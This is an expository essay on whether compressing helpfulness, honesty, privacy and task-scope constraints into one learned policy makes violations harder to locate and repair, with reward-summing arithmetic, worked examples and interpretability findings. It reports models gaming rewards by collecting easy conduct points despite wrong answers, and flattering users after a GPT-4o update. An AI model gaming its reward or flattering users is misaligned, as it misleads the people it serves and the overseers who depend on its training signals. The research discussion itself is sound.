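# Whether compressing many constraints into one learned policy makes violations harder to locate and repair

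## What constraints, policies and repairs are

Developers want an AI assistant to be useful, tell the truth, keep personal data confidential, refuse certain requests and do only what its user has authorised. They instil most of these requirements through training, which stores the results in the weights of a single neural network, the billions of numbers that together determine how the network turns an input into an output. When the assistant breaks a requirement, someone has to find and correct the fault. Researchers disagree about whether storing the requirements together makes this harder.

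In machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a language model, the policy is the set of trained weights that turns a given text into a reply. A constraint is a requirement on behaviour that developers try to train a model to meet, and a violation is a case where the trained model breaks one.

Suppose an insurance company offers its customers an assistant that can read claim files and send e-mail. The assistant should answer the customer's question (helpfulness), state nothing that the file does not support (honesty), reveal no customer's data to anyone else (privacy) and change only the records it was asked to change (staying within its authorised task). Developers have published versions of all four constraints. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks that its Claude models be honest and helpful. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*,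 Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe safety training at OpenAI whose rule categories include privacy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) covers control of side effects and respect for "scopes of autonomy". OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec* (2025), its written account of intended behaviour. In the 2026 post, OpenAI attributes the mismatch to training, which lags behind the text, sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

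### From many constraints to one training signal

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Most behavioural constraints enter afterwards, in post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's version of post-training. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of good replies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it writes replies to a prompt, the developer rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely.

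Constraints enter this process in several ways. In one, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Developers also train models on written principles. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses. At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues put the relevant safety rules into the prompt, have a model reason about them and answer, and discard unsafe answers. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train on the remaining reasoning and answers. The trained model has to rely on its weights to follow rules it no longer sees in the prompt.

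Another method turns rules into scores. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a written policy into small yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains an apology or judges the user. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is the reward model's helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of 18 to 23 such features. The number of features depends on whether the right response is to comply, refuse flatly or refuse with care.

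The general form is a weighted sum, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call common practice:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

Each r is the score for one requirement, and each w is the importance the developer gives it. Suppose a man asks the insurance assistant for his former wife's new address. Reply A gives it to him, while Reply B declines and offers to forward a letter. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the sums are as follows.

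| | Helpful | Honest | Private | Within task | R, all weights 1 | R, helpfulness weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reply B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, training favours the reply that protects her privacy. If the developer triples the weight on helpfulness, training favours the reply that leaks her information, even though the privacy score hasn't changed.

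Choosing good weights does not fully solve this. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for an agent, describes the same weakness. The developers gave the model points for a correct answer and added points for good conduct, such as grounding answers in retrieved material and avoiding redundant steps. The model could earn the conduct points even when its answer was wrong, and they were often easier to get than the points for a correct answer.

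Some developers therefore combine scores differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a large penalty whenever the safety score falls below a threshold. Liu and colleagues test a rule that grants the easier reward only once the harder one reaches a set level. Yuan and colleagues multiply helpfulness by safety, so reply A would score 1 × 0 = 0 and reply B 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These rules make it harder for a high score on one constraint to offset a low score on another, but they still produce a single number per reply.

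Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, then reduces that number further. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. Liu and colleagues give an example with two replies and two pass-or-fail rewards, here taken to be honesty and privacy. If one reply fails both and the other passes one, the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. They are the same if the better reply passes both. Liu and colleagues' own method normalises each reward separately before adding, which gives −1.4142 and 1.4142 in the second case. In their experiments, it trained better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. Even with this method, if the rewards have equal weights, a reply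 that is better only on honesty receives the same advantage as one that is better only on privacy.

In simplified form, the update is

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, A its advantage, πθ the policy and θ the list of all its weights. The gradient term ∇θ gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would make the reply more probable. Unless the developer freezes part of the network, every weight has an entry in that list. An update that answers to a privacy failure may therefore change any weight, including weights on which the assistant's honesty depends. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a training report according to which a weak reward signal for a single capability can disrupt training across domains.

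### Three senses of "locate"

Suppose the insurance assistant does give out the address. An engineer trying to locate the fault could look in the weights, the internal activations, or the training that produced them.

Locating the leak in the weights means identifying a limited set of them, perhaps one layer or some entries of one matrix, that affects the leaking when changed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it reads a text and composes a reply, so they differ from input to input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Locating the leak in the activations might mean finding a pattern that normally appears when someone requests another person's data, and showing that the assistant leaks when the pattern is missing. Locating it in training means identifying the examples, ratings or reward terms that taught the model to leak.

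OpenAI has published an unusually complete account of tracing a fault through training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit in its models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Staff then compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher. OpenAI does not identify a weight or activation pattern in its account of the search. The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, so the effect spread beyond the setting where that reward applied. Anthropic reports a similar impression in its constitution, that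 training even quite narrow behaviour into Claude often has broad effects, but gives no measurements.

A search through training can also turn up several possible causes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

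Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to make this kind of search systematic. They take copies of a model saved at successive points in training and ask a second model to describe, in plain language, how the replies changed. Their algorithm keeps the description that best accounts for the reward, then looks for another that accounts for the rest. The resulting weighted list captured more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open-source reward models. In a safety case study, it exposed an unwanted incentive to discuss illegal acts more permissively. A readable reward helps, but the fault need not be in the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a policy can learn a poor solution even when the reward accurately reflects what people want.

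### What a repair has to achieve

A repair is a change that stops the violation, including in new cases, while keeping other behaviour acceptable. It must pass four tests. First, the assistant no longer gives the man the address when he repeats his request. Second, it also withholds the address when he rewords the request, writes in another language, or claims to be a courier. Third, its other behaviour stays acceptable. For example, it still tells the woman herself which address is on file and is no less honest than before. Fourth, the repair lasts when the developer trains the model further for an unrelated purpose. Collateral damage is unwanted change in behaviour that the repair was meant to leave alone.

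Real repairs often pass some of these tests and fail others. To fix GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI changed its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and then restored the whole model to its previous version, which took about 24 hours. This removed the fault quickly, but it also removed everything else in the update, including work on memory and fresher data.

The model's habit of mentioning goblins took longer to fix. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than its predecessor. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool, which changed the model's behavior in that product but left its weights unchanged. It also published a command that lets users start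 Codex without the instruction.

Both cases started with people noticing something odd. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before that launch, and some of its expert testers could say only that the model felt slightly off. Detecting a violation is a separate task from locating it, and a developer can fail to detect one with any architecture.

### Entanglement, superposition and ways to intervene

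Entanglement is the degree to which two behaviours or bodies of knowledge share weights or internal representations. If the assistant uses mostly the same weights or representations to recognise confidential details and unsupported claims, its privacy and honesty are entangled. Two behaviours may share a great deal in one layer and very little in the next.

Superposition is a form of sharing in which a layer of a network represents more features of a text than the layer has dimensions. The layer represents each feature, such as "this is a street address", as a direction in a space. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature partly activates others.

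Model editing means changing a few weights directly to alter one fact or behaviour. The engineer calculates the change instead of doing more ordinary training. An edit might replace an outdated claims deadline that the insurance assistant has memorised.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour. The engineer supplies a forget set, the examples whose effect should disappear, and usually a retain set, examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. For the insurance assistant, the forget set could hold customer records that were included in its training data by mistake.

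Steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. While the model runs, the engineer adds a chosen direction to its activations to strengthen or weaken a trait, such as caution with personal data. When the engineer stops adding the direction, the model behaves as before.

### The question in testable form

For a fixed set of constraints, does training them into shared weights raise the cost of locating and repairing one of them?

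The set of constraints has to stay fixed because a system with forty constraints will give its developers more trouble than one with four, however they store them. The question also requires a comparison, because a large network would be hard to inspect even with a single constraint trained into it. Evidence that engineers cannot find a behaviour in the weights therefore does not show that the other constraints make it harder to find.

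A controlled experiment would start from one pretrained model and produce two versions. In the first, all four of the insurance assistant's constraints would share the same weights. In the second, privacy would have its own component, such as a filter or a small add-on network, and the other three would share the weights. The experimenter would plant the same privacy violation in both versions and give two equally skilled teams the same tools. The difficulty of locating the violation would be measured by the labour, computing time and number of examples each team needs to identify a cause, counted separately for weights, activations and training. The difficulty of repair would be measured by the effort needed to pass all four tests, plus any remaining collateral damage.

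Locating a violation and repairing it can differ in difficulty. A team might stop the leak with a few hundred new training examples without ever finding its source in the weights. Or it might find the exact source and then discover that every change there damages the assistant's honesty.

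## The case that compression makes violations harder to find and repair

Engineers complained about entangled machine-learning systems well before developers trained language models to follow written rules. Sculley and colleagues, drawing on their experience at Google, coined the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, give the example of changing one feature's default value from 0 to −1, which can drastically alter the whole system's behaviour. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) contrasts ordinary software, where programmers keep clear boundaries between parts, with complex trained models, which can erode those boundaries.

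More recently, researchers have extended this complaint to behavioural constraints. They argue that if a model's constraints are all combined in one policy, engineers can't inspect or correct any part of that policy separately.

### The flattening problem

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, presented this argument at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They describe an agent in two lines. At each step t, it updates an internal state b from a new observation o, and its policy π then picks an action a:

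b(t) = u(b(t−1), o(t))

a(t) = π(b(t))

For a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next stretch of text. The function π has to determine how to reach the goal, what the norms allow, and what to do when the two conflict. Jahn and colleagues call this compression the "flattening problem". They think these kinds of reasoning are too different to merge. They also object on engineering grounds that designers who merge them can't build, test or verify one without the others.

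The running example is an AI therapist that should help its patients, keep their secrets, respect their wishes and report a foreseeable risk of self-harm. If a patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself, and the therapist tells nobody, it may have missed the danger, seen the danger but ranked confidentiality above it, or reached the right conclusion but failed to act on it. Each fault needs a different repair, but the therapist's behavior is the same in all three cases. In a flattened agent, whose constraints have been compressed into one learned policy π, an investigator can examine only π.

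Jahn and colleagues list four consequences. The reasons for a decision become inaccessible, especially when a deep network implements π (opacity). Constraints that exist only implicitly in the policy tend to fail in new situations (brittleness). People affected by a decision have no explicit rule to challenge or ask someone to revise (a contestability deficit). Finally, anyone verifying the agent's safety has to check the entire policy, because they can't verify any part of it separately.

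Opacity and whole-policy verification would make violations harder to locate. The contestability deficit makes them harder to repair, because the patient's family can object to the silence, but nobody can show them the rule behind it and change it. Brittleness would cause more violations and would also make repairs fail as soon as someone rewords the request.

Part of the difficulty is that norms apply to types of action. A therapist has a reason to respect privacy, but no standing reason for or against a particular string of words. Jahn and his co-author Kevin Baum develop this point with others in a later paper, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026). They imagine an e-mail agent that negotiates a deal and must not disclose the private messages it handles. As a norm, the requirement covers forwarding, quoting, paraphrasing and forms of disclosure that nobody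 has thought of yet. It also means the prospect of closing the deal doesn't count as a reason to disclose at all.

According to Baum and colleagues, a reward can capture neither feature. It is assigned to single recorded episodes, and it measures the breach and the deal on the same scale. The norm becomes a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh, as happened in the insurance example when the developer tripled the weight on helpfulness. Baum and colleagues find the same structure in Safe RLHF, a method that treats harmlessness as an explicit constraint but enforces it through a penalty. Training raises or lowers that penalty until the constraint holds on average.

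An engineer who discovers a leak of private information can increase the penalty for leaking, but that may shift every decision that weighs privacy, including whether to tell a customer which address the company has on file for her. The engineer may instead want an order of precedence, in which a danger to life overrides confidentiality and confidentiality overrides convenience. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that a single trained function cannot hold such an order, because it records how strongly each consideration counts but loses which one overrides which.

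### Alignment Waste

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar diagnosis by asking what happens to safety work after training. They object to methods that work out what good behaviour is and train a policy to produce it in the same process. The classic case is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations by solving

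max over R, min over π: E_expert[R] − E_π[R]

Here R is a candidate reward, π a candidate policy, and E the average reward that the expert or the policy collects. The algorithm trains a policy to maximise the current reward, adjusts the reward so that the expert again scores higher than the policy, and repeats. The resulting reward depends on what the policy happened to try. If the policy never explores some kind of situation, the algorithm never learns how much to reward good behaviour there.

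Malomgré and Simoens see the same coupling in training from human feedback, most prominently in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. After training, the preferences exist only in the policy's weights. *ArGen* (2025) also objects that neither DPO nor training on AI feedback produces modular units that a developer could swap when a regulation changes.

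Malomgré and Simoens call the result Alignment Waste, meaning safety work that developers can neither transfer to a new architecture nor correct without retraining. If the insurance company replaces its model, it has to train the new one to protect privacy from scratch. If the old model leaks private information, the engineers have no separate record of what it learned about privacy, so they can't tell whether the company rewarded the wrong thing or the policy learned the right thing badly. This difficulty in diagnosing the fault applies fully only to DPO, since a developer who trained with a reward model can keep that model and test it.

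Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, add that a narrow failure may force developers to retrain or roll back a whole component. OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this description because it also discarded work on memory. But a rollback is also a quick way to stop a fault, so OpenAI's choice doesn't show that a narrower repair was impossible.

### From a summed score to crowded weights

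Neither group works through what happens inside the weights. An argument for that part has to start with the training signal.

Adding the scores loses information about which constraint a reply met or broke. In the earlier case of two replies and two pass-or-fail rewards, Liu and colleagues count six possible pairs of total scores, but GRPO produces only two different training signals from them. Their method, which normalises each reward separately, produces three.

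With three replies, adding the scores can remove the training signal entirely. Suppose two replies are honest but leak an address, and the third keeps the address private but contains a lie. The honesty scores are (1, 1, 0) and the privacy scores are (0, 0, 1). Every reply totals 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the group contributes nothing to training even though every reply violates a constraint. Liu and colleagues' method computes advantages for each reward separately, about (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for honesty and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for privacy, but with equal weights these cancel when the algorithm adds them. Their claim that the method gives non-zero advantages in this case therefore holds for each reward separately, but not for the equally weighted sum.

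Adding the rewards together can also lead training to discourage correct answers. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage when other rewards bring its total below the group's mean. In the insurance example with the weight on helpfulness tripled, the reply that protects the address scores 4.5, below the mean of 4.75, so training makes that reply less likely.

Summing the scores removes this information from the update, but the developer can still log each score beforehand. OpenAI found the source of its models' goblin habit because staff could examine one reward signal separately. Summing therefore makes a fault in the weights harder to locate, but has much less effect on locating a fault in the training if the developer kept good records.

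The next step of the argument concerns shared weights. An update meant for one reply, y, also changes the probability of another reply, y′, to a different prompt, x′. For small updates,

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

where η is the size of the step and A the advantage of y. The bracket multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the result is zero, the gradients are at right angles and y′ stays as likely as before. If it is positive, an update that makes y more likely makes y′ more likely too. That is welcome if y′ is a similar refusal to another stranger, and harmful if y′ is a refusal to tell a customer her own address.

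Some overlap is useful, because a repair can carry over to reworded requests only if they share something with the case the engineer corrected. The engineer needs overlap among the requests that should change together, and very little between those requests and the rest.

When a model has enough constraints, some must overlap, for the same reason that features overlap in superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to each other. For example, three lines spread as evenly as possible on a sheet of paper are 60 degrees apart, and each pair overlaps by 0.5 (the cosine of the angle). Once a model has more constraints than free directions, a change made for one constraint must also affect another. Pretraining already uses the weights to store grammar, facts and skills that developers want to keep, so there are fewer free directions than weights.

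### A worked example with two constraints

A model with two weights, w = (−1, −0.5), is enough to show the problem. The assistant describes each request by two numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. It withholds the address if the sum is above 0 and discloses it if the sum is below 0.

A stranger's request is a = (1, 0), and constraint A requires w·a to be above 0. A customer's request for her own address is b = (0.6, 0.8), and constraint B requires w·b to be below 0. At the moment,

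w·a = (−1)(1) + (−0.5)(0) = −1

w·b = (−1)(0.6) + (−0.5)(0.8) = −1

The assistant gives the address to both people, so it satisfies B and violates A.

Suppose an engineer wants to raise w·a to +1, which leaves some margin for error. The shortest change that does this is (2, 0). It also raises w·b by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, to 0.2, so the assistant now refuses to tell the customer her own address. The change (2, −1.5) repairs A and leaves w·b at −1. Its length is 2.5, or 1.25 times the length of the shortest change. The table adds two more options.

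| Change to the weights | Length | w·a (must be above 0) | w·b (must be below 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (2, −1.5) | 2.5 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, −0.3) | 2.02 | 1 | −0.04 |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.28 |

Length matters because a longer change can disturb more behaviour that nobody thought to protect. The engineer also has to know about b. If she trains only on strangers' requests, every update points along a, and she reaches (2, 0) with no sign that anything is wrong.

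The factor of 1.25 comes from a general formula. Let a and b both have length 1, and call their overlap c = a·b. To leave B exactly where it was, the engineer can use only the part of a that is perpendicular to b. That part is a − c·b, and its length is √(1 − c²). Reaching the same target this way takes a change that is longer by the factor

1 / √(1 − c²)

An overlap of 0.6 gives 1.25, one of 0.95 gives 3.2, and one of 0.99 gives about 7. At an overlap of 1, the model represents both requests identically, so no change to the weights can make it treat them differently.

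Each further independent constraint limits the changes the engineer can make. With two weights, if she has to hold both B and another independent constraint exactly, she cannot change the weights. Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose she must protect m behaviours whose directions are perpendicular to each other, and each overlaps with a by only 0.1. The factor is then 1/√(1 − 0.01m), which is about 1.4 for 50 protected behaviours and 10 for 99. At 100, there is no exact repair, however many weights the model has.

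This shows that overlap makes a repair harder and that an exact repair is impossible once no free dimensions remain. It is much less clear how far the result applies to a language model.

One reason for doubt is that B only has to stay below 0, not exactly where it was. The change (2, −0.3) keeps it below 0 and is only about 1% longer than the shortest change. The change (1.2, 0) repairs A without breaking B because it aims for a smaller margin. Both repairs are fragile, since a slightly different request could fall on the wrong side of the line, but they are much smaller than the formula suggests.

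The overlap also depends on the network's size. Real networks have billions of weights, and two random directions in even a million dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.001, which makes the factor practically 1. The assistant's four constraints would hardly affect each other if each were a single random direction, but privacy covers countless possible requests, each with its own direction. These directions also aren't random. A stranger's request for a customer's address, for example, resembles the customer's own request for it. Calculation alone can't determine how many independent directions a constraint occupies.

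The example is also linear, with a and b fixed. In a deep network, earlier layers compute the numbers that describe a request, and training can change those layers too. The model might come to represent strangers and customers more differently, which would lower c and make the repair easier. But the gradients also change direction as the weights change, so a large update can have side effects that the formula doesn't account for.

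### Norms, goals and single constraints

Jahn and colleagues want to separate norms from goals, mainly because they see obeying a norm and pursuing a goal as different kinds of reasoning. That gives little support for separating constraints from each other, such as honesty from privacy, since both are norms. A developer could take their advice and still train every norm into a single network.

Their own design stores norms as separate ranked rules, but when the ranking doesn't settle a conflict, the choice goes back to the agent's neural component. In their example, this happens when the patient who has said he will hurt himself also asks the therapist not to intervene. The hardest decisions may therefore remain as opaque as before.

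*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, distinguishes alignment forgetting, where a model loses good behaviour it used to show, from alignment conflict, where two norms that apply at the same time are incompatible. Shared weights can cause forgetting, but storing the norms of confidentiality and reporting a danger in separate modules wouldn't remove the conflict between them. When a repair to one constraint damages another, an experimenter has to rule out such a conflict before attributing the damage to shared weights. The survey agrees with Jahn and colleagues on current practice, reporting that the few methods for continual alignment all work on the full policy and that none keeps safety norms and helpfulness in separate, identifiable sub-policies.

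Baum and colleagues limit their claim to what the training objective encodes. They allow that "something constraint-like might emerge inside the network", although nothing in the objective selects for it. A flattened signal could therefore still produce weights in which privacy and honesty are easy to tell apart, and only examining trained models can show whether it does. The paper also exempts supervised fine-tuning from its claim about prices, because training on good replies attaches no penalty to bad ones. Since developers usually combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, a model may learn part of what it knows about privacy without any such penalty.

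Researchers who distrust a single score disagree about how much using several would help. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends keeping the scores as a vector, so that trade-offs stay visible, and treating some constraints as vetoes that helpfulness cannot outweigh. Baum and colleagues think a vector helps only under a strict ranking in which the norm always comes before the task, and point out that practical methods achieve this only within a tolerance. Jahn and colleagues say that even a multi-dimensional target collapses different standards into one.

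### Moving constraints out of the policy

None of these authors measured whether a repair is harder when constraints share a policy. Jahn and colleagues illustrate their design with the therapist example and leave evaluating the design to future work. Malomgré and Simoens published their account of Alignment Waste in a conference track called "Blue Sky Ideas".

*The Alignment Flywheel* comes closest to testing this. Malomgré and Simoens took a learned model that scores points in a cube by how well they match an expert's path, and checked it on a grid of 8,000 cells. The model gave undeserved rewards to 4,927 cells away from the path. Over 12 rounds, a program suppressed the score around these flaws by adding local corrections outside the model, without retraining it. This removed all 4,927 undeserved rewards and preserved all 783 cells near the path that were worth keeping.

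The repair was clean, but every flaw had a known position in a three-dimensional space, unlike a tendency to leak addresses. Malomgré and Simoens didn't try to remove the same flaws by retraining the model, so the result can't show that a repair inside the weights would have been harder. Even in the cube, the program had to shrink or reject corrections that would have damaged neighbouring good cells, and a simpler version with corrections of a fixed width still hadn't finished after 25 rounds.

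A second scenario used a mock patient portal, where a checking system reviewed draft replies to 15 fixed cases. At first, it referred nine for further review. After two updates to the checking system, it referred none, while the component that wrote the drafts stayed the same. Malomgré and Simoens present this as a demonstration that the procedure runs and do not claim that it is safe for clinical use.

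Their proposal to learn the reward separately also has a difficulty, which they acknowledge. Models that judge a new case by comparing it with stored examples are easy to edit, because each example affects only similar cases, but they often struggle when inputs have many dimensions. Deep networks generalise better, but Malomgré and Simoens concede that these networks "lack parameter editability" and risk forgetting earlier behaviour during updates. Judging whether a message reveals a secret probably takes a deep network, so a privacy constraint moved from the policy into a separate reward model may still be hard to edit.

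Repairing the reward model might still have some advantage, because a network that only judges replies has fewer other behaviours to damage than one that also writes them. But correcting the reward model does not change a policy that has already trained on its earlier judgements. The developer has to retrain the policy or use the corrected model to filter replies while the assistant runs.

Malomgré and Simoens turn to model editing and unlearning for ways to change the inside of deep reward models. The techniques they list include edits restricted to directions that leave protected behaviour unchanged, as the change (2, −1.5) does in the worked example. They write that work in these fields has shown that removing concepts from entangled weights is feasible in principle. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that developers cannot correct a policy without retraining it, because if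 engineers can edit a deep reward model this way, they may be able to edit a deep policy too.

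## The case that constraints stay separable, and the case that repair need not locate them

Many interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, think constraints learned from one summed score often stay distinct enough for an engineer to tell apart. Other researchers think a developer can repair a violation without knowing where the network stores the violated constraint.

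### Room for many directions

The account of superposition assumed that a layer represents each feature of a text as a direction in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in the layer's activations. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis.

In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. Take two random vectors u and v of length 1, and turn the axes so that u points along the first one. The overlap u·v is then v's first coordinate, v1. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical size is

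√E[v1²] = 1/√d

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives a width of d = 4,096 for LLaMA-1 7B and Mistral 7B, two fairly small language models. At that width, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the angle is within about one degree of 90°. With an overlap this small, holding a second constraint exactly fixed makes a repair only about 0.01% longer.

Only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular in such a space, but far more can be nearly so. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many features a layer can hold. Each feature i has a representation vector ai, which the layer adds to its activations with a strength zi. To measure the feature, an engineer or a later layer multiplies the activations by a probe vector bi:

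reading of feature i = zi (bi·ai) + sum over all other features j of zj (bi·aj)

The sum is interference from the other features. If at most k features are active at once, each with strength no greater than 1, and every overlap bi·aj is below ε/k, the interference stays below ε. Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough for m features. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, as long as any one text activates only a few of them. With 20 other features active at full strength and random overlaps of 1/64, the interference would typically be √20/64, or about 0.07, against a signal of 1.

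Overlapping directions needn't be a problem either. Garg and colleagues show that accurate readings require each feature's representation vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors, not to their representation vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, states the usual rule that two features can change independently only if their directions are perpendicular.

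Suppose a layer stores privacy along (1, 0) and honesty along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Despite the overlap, the probe (1, −0.75) measures only privacy, and (0, 1.25) only honesty. If later layers use these probes, an engineer can strengthen privacy without affecting honesty. If they read honesty along (0.6, 0.8) instead, each unit of added privacy raises the honesty reading by 0.6. To predict the side effects, the engineer has to know how the rest of the network reads the layer.

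### Traits as directions

This argument helps an engineer only if real constraints correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sycophancy and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, for honesty in Llama 2 models, and for refusal and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Anthropic also links assistant-like behaviour in several open-weights models to a single direction that it can monitor and constrain. These directions arose in training, without anyone designing a module for each trait.

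Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* states this view ambitiously. Goodfire builds interpretability tools and maintains that these tools can "decompose models into distinct parts", each with a meaning attached. Its example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts teaches both habits. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to calculate how strongly the training update pushed on each feature. The resulting list included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So".

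This responds directly to the complaint about flattened training signals. Even if the reward is a single number, its effect on the network has parts, and an engineer may be able to inspect them before accepting the update. In the insurance example, she might see that training on a stranger's request strengthens both "protect addresses" and "refuse customers", and keep only the first. Goodfire says current tools can detect and shape broad traits such as caution fairly easily. In another essay, Goodfire suggests that such tools might have helped OpenAI find the cause of its testers' vague unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it.

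Supporters also have an answer to the side effects of steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) attributes them to treating a curved representation space as flat. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where there is no day, whereas a push along the curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. If this explanation is right, better maps of the geometry would reduce the side effects.

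### Readable directions that control nothing

The main difficulty is that a behaviour may not depend on the direction an engineer can read. The insurance assistant might represent "this message asks for personal data" because that helps it write a fitting reply, while its refusals depend on whether the message resembles requests it learned to refuse in training. A probe would then reliably detect requests for personal data, but strengthening the direction wouldn't prevent any leaks.

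*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the best direction for reading whether a model was about to call a tool was not the best one for controlling the call. The most effective direction for control was nearly perpendicular to the activations it acted on, so a search for directions with strong readings would have missed it.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent either. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervening on one direction can affect another perpendicular to it. A right angle also isn't good evidence that a network has separated two concepts, because random concepts look nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, as Lee and colleagues point out.

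Learned directions can also overlap much more than random ones. Luisto measured the vectors that models use to represent word fragments before any context. In GPT-2, whose width is 768, their average overlap was 0.27, while random directions would typically overlap by 0.036. Word fragments aren't constraints, but *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlations between some personality traits too, such as agreeableness and openness. When the researchers forced all the trait directions to be perpendicular, they lost much of their control over the traits, so they separated only pairs that overlapped by more than 0.5.

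Finally, further training can undo a repair aimed at particular directions. Goodfire concedes that simply removing the pirate directions from each update fails because the model learns the habit another way, though it says other algorithms avoid this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, suppressed a broad misbehaviour by holding down a few internal features during training, but the misbehaviour returned when training continued long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

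### Repairing behaviour without finding its source

An engineer can tell whether a repair passes all four tests by observing what the model does, without knowing where the network stores the constraint. She can measure the violation, train against it, and run regression tests after each change to check that whatever worked before still works. Locating the fault is worthwhile only if it makes repair easier or more reliable.

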